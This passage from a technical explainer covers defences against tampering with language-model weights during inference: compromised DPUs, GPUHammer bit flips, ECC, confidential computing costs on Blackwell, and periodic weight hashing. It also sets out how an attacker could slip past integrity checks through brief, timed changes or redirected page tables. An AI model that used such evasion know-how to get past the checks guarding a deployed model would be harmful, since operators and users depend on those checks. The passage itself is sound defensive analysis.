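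A compromised DPU can still misuse the memory it is allowed to access. Prompts and answers pass through it, so it could alter an answer on its way to the user without touching the weights. Encryption between the user and the inference server prevents this if the DPU doesn't hold the keys. That is a reason not to have the DPU handle encryption, even though offloading encryption is one of a DPU's selling points.

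#### Error correction

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. Typical codes correct one flipped bit in a group and detect two. Three or more flips in the same group may go undetected, or the hardware may change the data to another wrong value while trying to correct it.

NVIDIA recommends turning ECC on in response to GPUHammer. The GPUHammer paper reports that ECC slows model inference on the A6000 by up to 10% and reduces memory capacity by 6.25%, or 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. Data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 have ECC on by default, so their operators have usually accepted the tradeoff already.

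ECC can't detect changes that a compromised DPU makes to weights in memory, because the memory controller calculates new check bits whenever a device writes data. The altered weights therefore match their check bits.

#### Memory encryption and its cost on Blackwell

A confidential VM has an advantage over the IOMMU because the hardware treats the host's devices as untrusted from the start, so an administrator or intruder on the host can't give a DPU access by changing a setting. If Eclypsium's demonstration had run the model in a confidential VM with a GPU in confidential mode, the DPU should not have been able to change the model's weights. CNN's report doesn't mention a test of this.

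NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that the protection doesn't extend to the network or storage outside the protected environment. A compromised DPU could therefore still delay or drop a customer's requests.

Encryption alone is also a weak defence against random bit flips. Memory encryption typically works on blocks of 16 bytes, which hold eight FP16 weights. If one encrypted bit flips, decryption turns all eight weights into random values. A random FP16 value has an even chance of having 1 as its first exponent bit, which means a size of at least 2 or an invalid number. The chance that at least one of the eight is affected is:

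```
1 − (1/2)^8  =  99.6%
```

Most weights in a language model are far smaller than 2. An attacker could no longer choose the new value but could still ruin the model. Preventing this also requires an integrity check, so that the hardware stops when the data doesn't match.

In NVIDIA's test of a large Qwen model on Blackwell GPUs, confidential mode reduced output by 1.0% to 7.5%. These figures cover the mode as a whole, so the effect of memory encryption alone isn't known. An operator would need about 101 to 108 GPUs in this mode to match the output of 100 ordinary ones. The protection seems worth the extra GPUs for a model that gives medical advice or has access to sensitive systems. However, EnclaveX measured much larger losses with a small Llama model on an older GPU, so operators should test their actual workload first.

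#### Hashing the weights again

Of these defences, only hashing the weights while the model runs examines the weights themselves. Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry showed that a GPU can hash a model quickly, and the similar framework for Intel GPUs includes a sample command that repeats the check every 30 seconds.

GPUs that can together read 3 terabytes a second would need at least 0.047 seconds to read 140 gigabytes of weights, which is 0.16% of a 30-second interval. If the hash calculation made this ten times slower, the check would take 1.6% of the interval. That slowdown looks acceptable, but an operator would have to measure the real one because the check competes with the model for memory access.

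Checking a small random sample of blocks would take less computation but would be much less likely to detect a flipped bit. At Sentry's block size of 8,192 bytes, 140 gigabytes divides into about 17 million blocks. If a single bit has flipped, checking 1% of the blocks has a 1% chance of finding it. The check has to cover every block to be of much use against GPUHammer.

Brief changes are harder to catch. Suppose an attacker changes the weights for 3 seconds, just long enough to affect one answer, then restores them. The attacker could avoid every check if they ran at fixed times. Checks at unpredictable times, 30 seconds apart on average, would have roughly a 10% chance of catching the change, and about a 65% chance of catching at least one if the attacker did this ten times.

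The check also has to run where the attacker can't interfere with it. A DPU that can rewrite the weights in main memory may also be able to rewrite the program that hashes them or the approved hash it checks against. An attacker with control of the GPU's page tables could in principle direct the hashing program to a clean copy while the model used an altered one. The hashing program should therefore run inside the confidential VM and GPU, with its code in the launch measurement. It should include the latest hash in the evidence it sends to an outside verifier, so that the decision to stop using the model doesn't depend on the server under attack.
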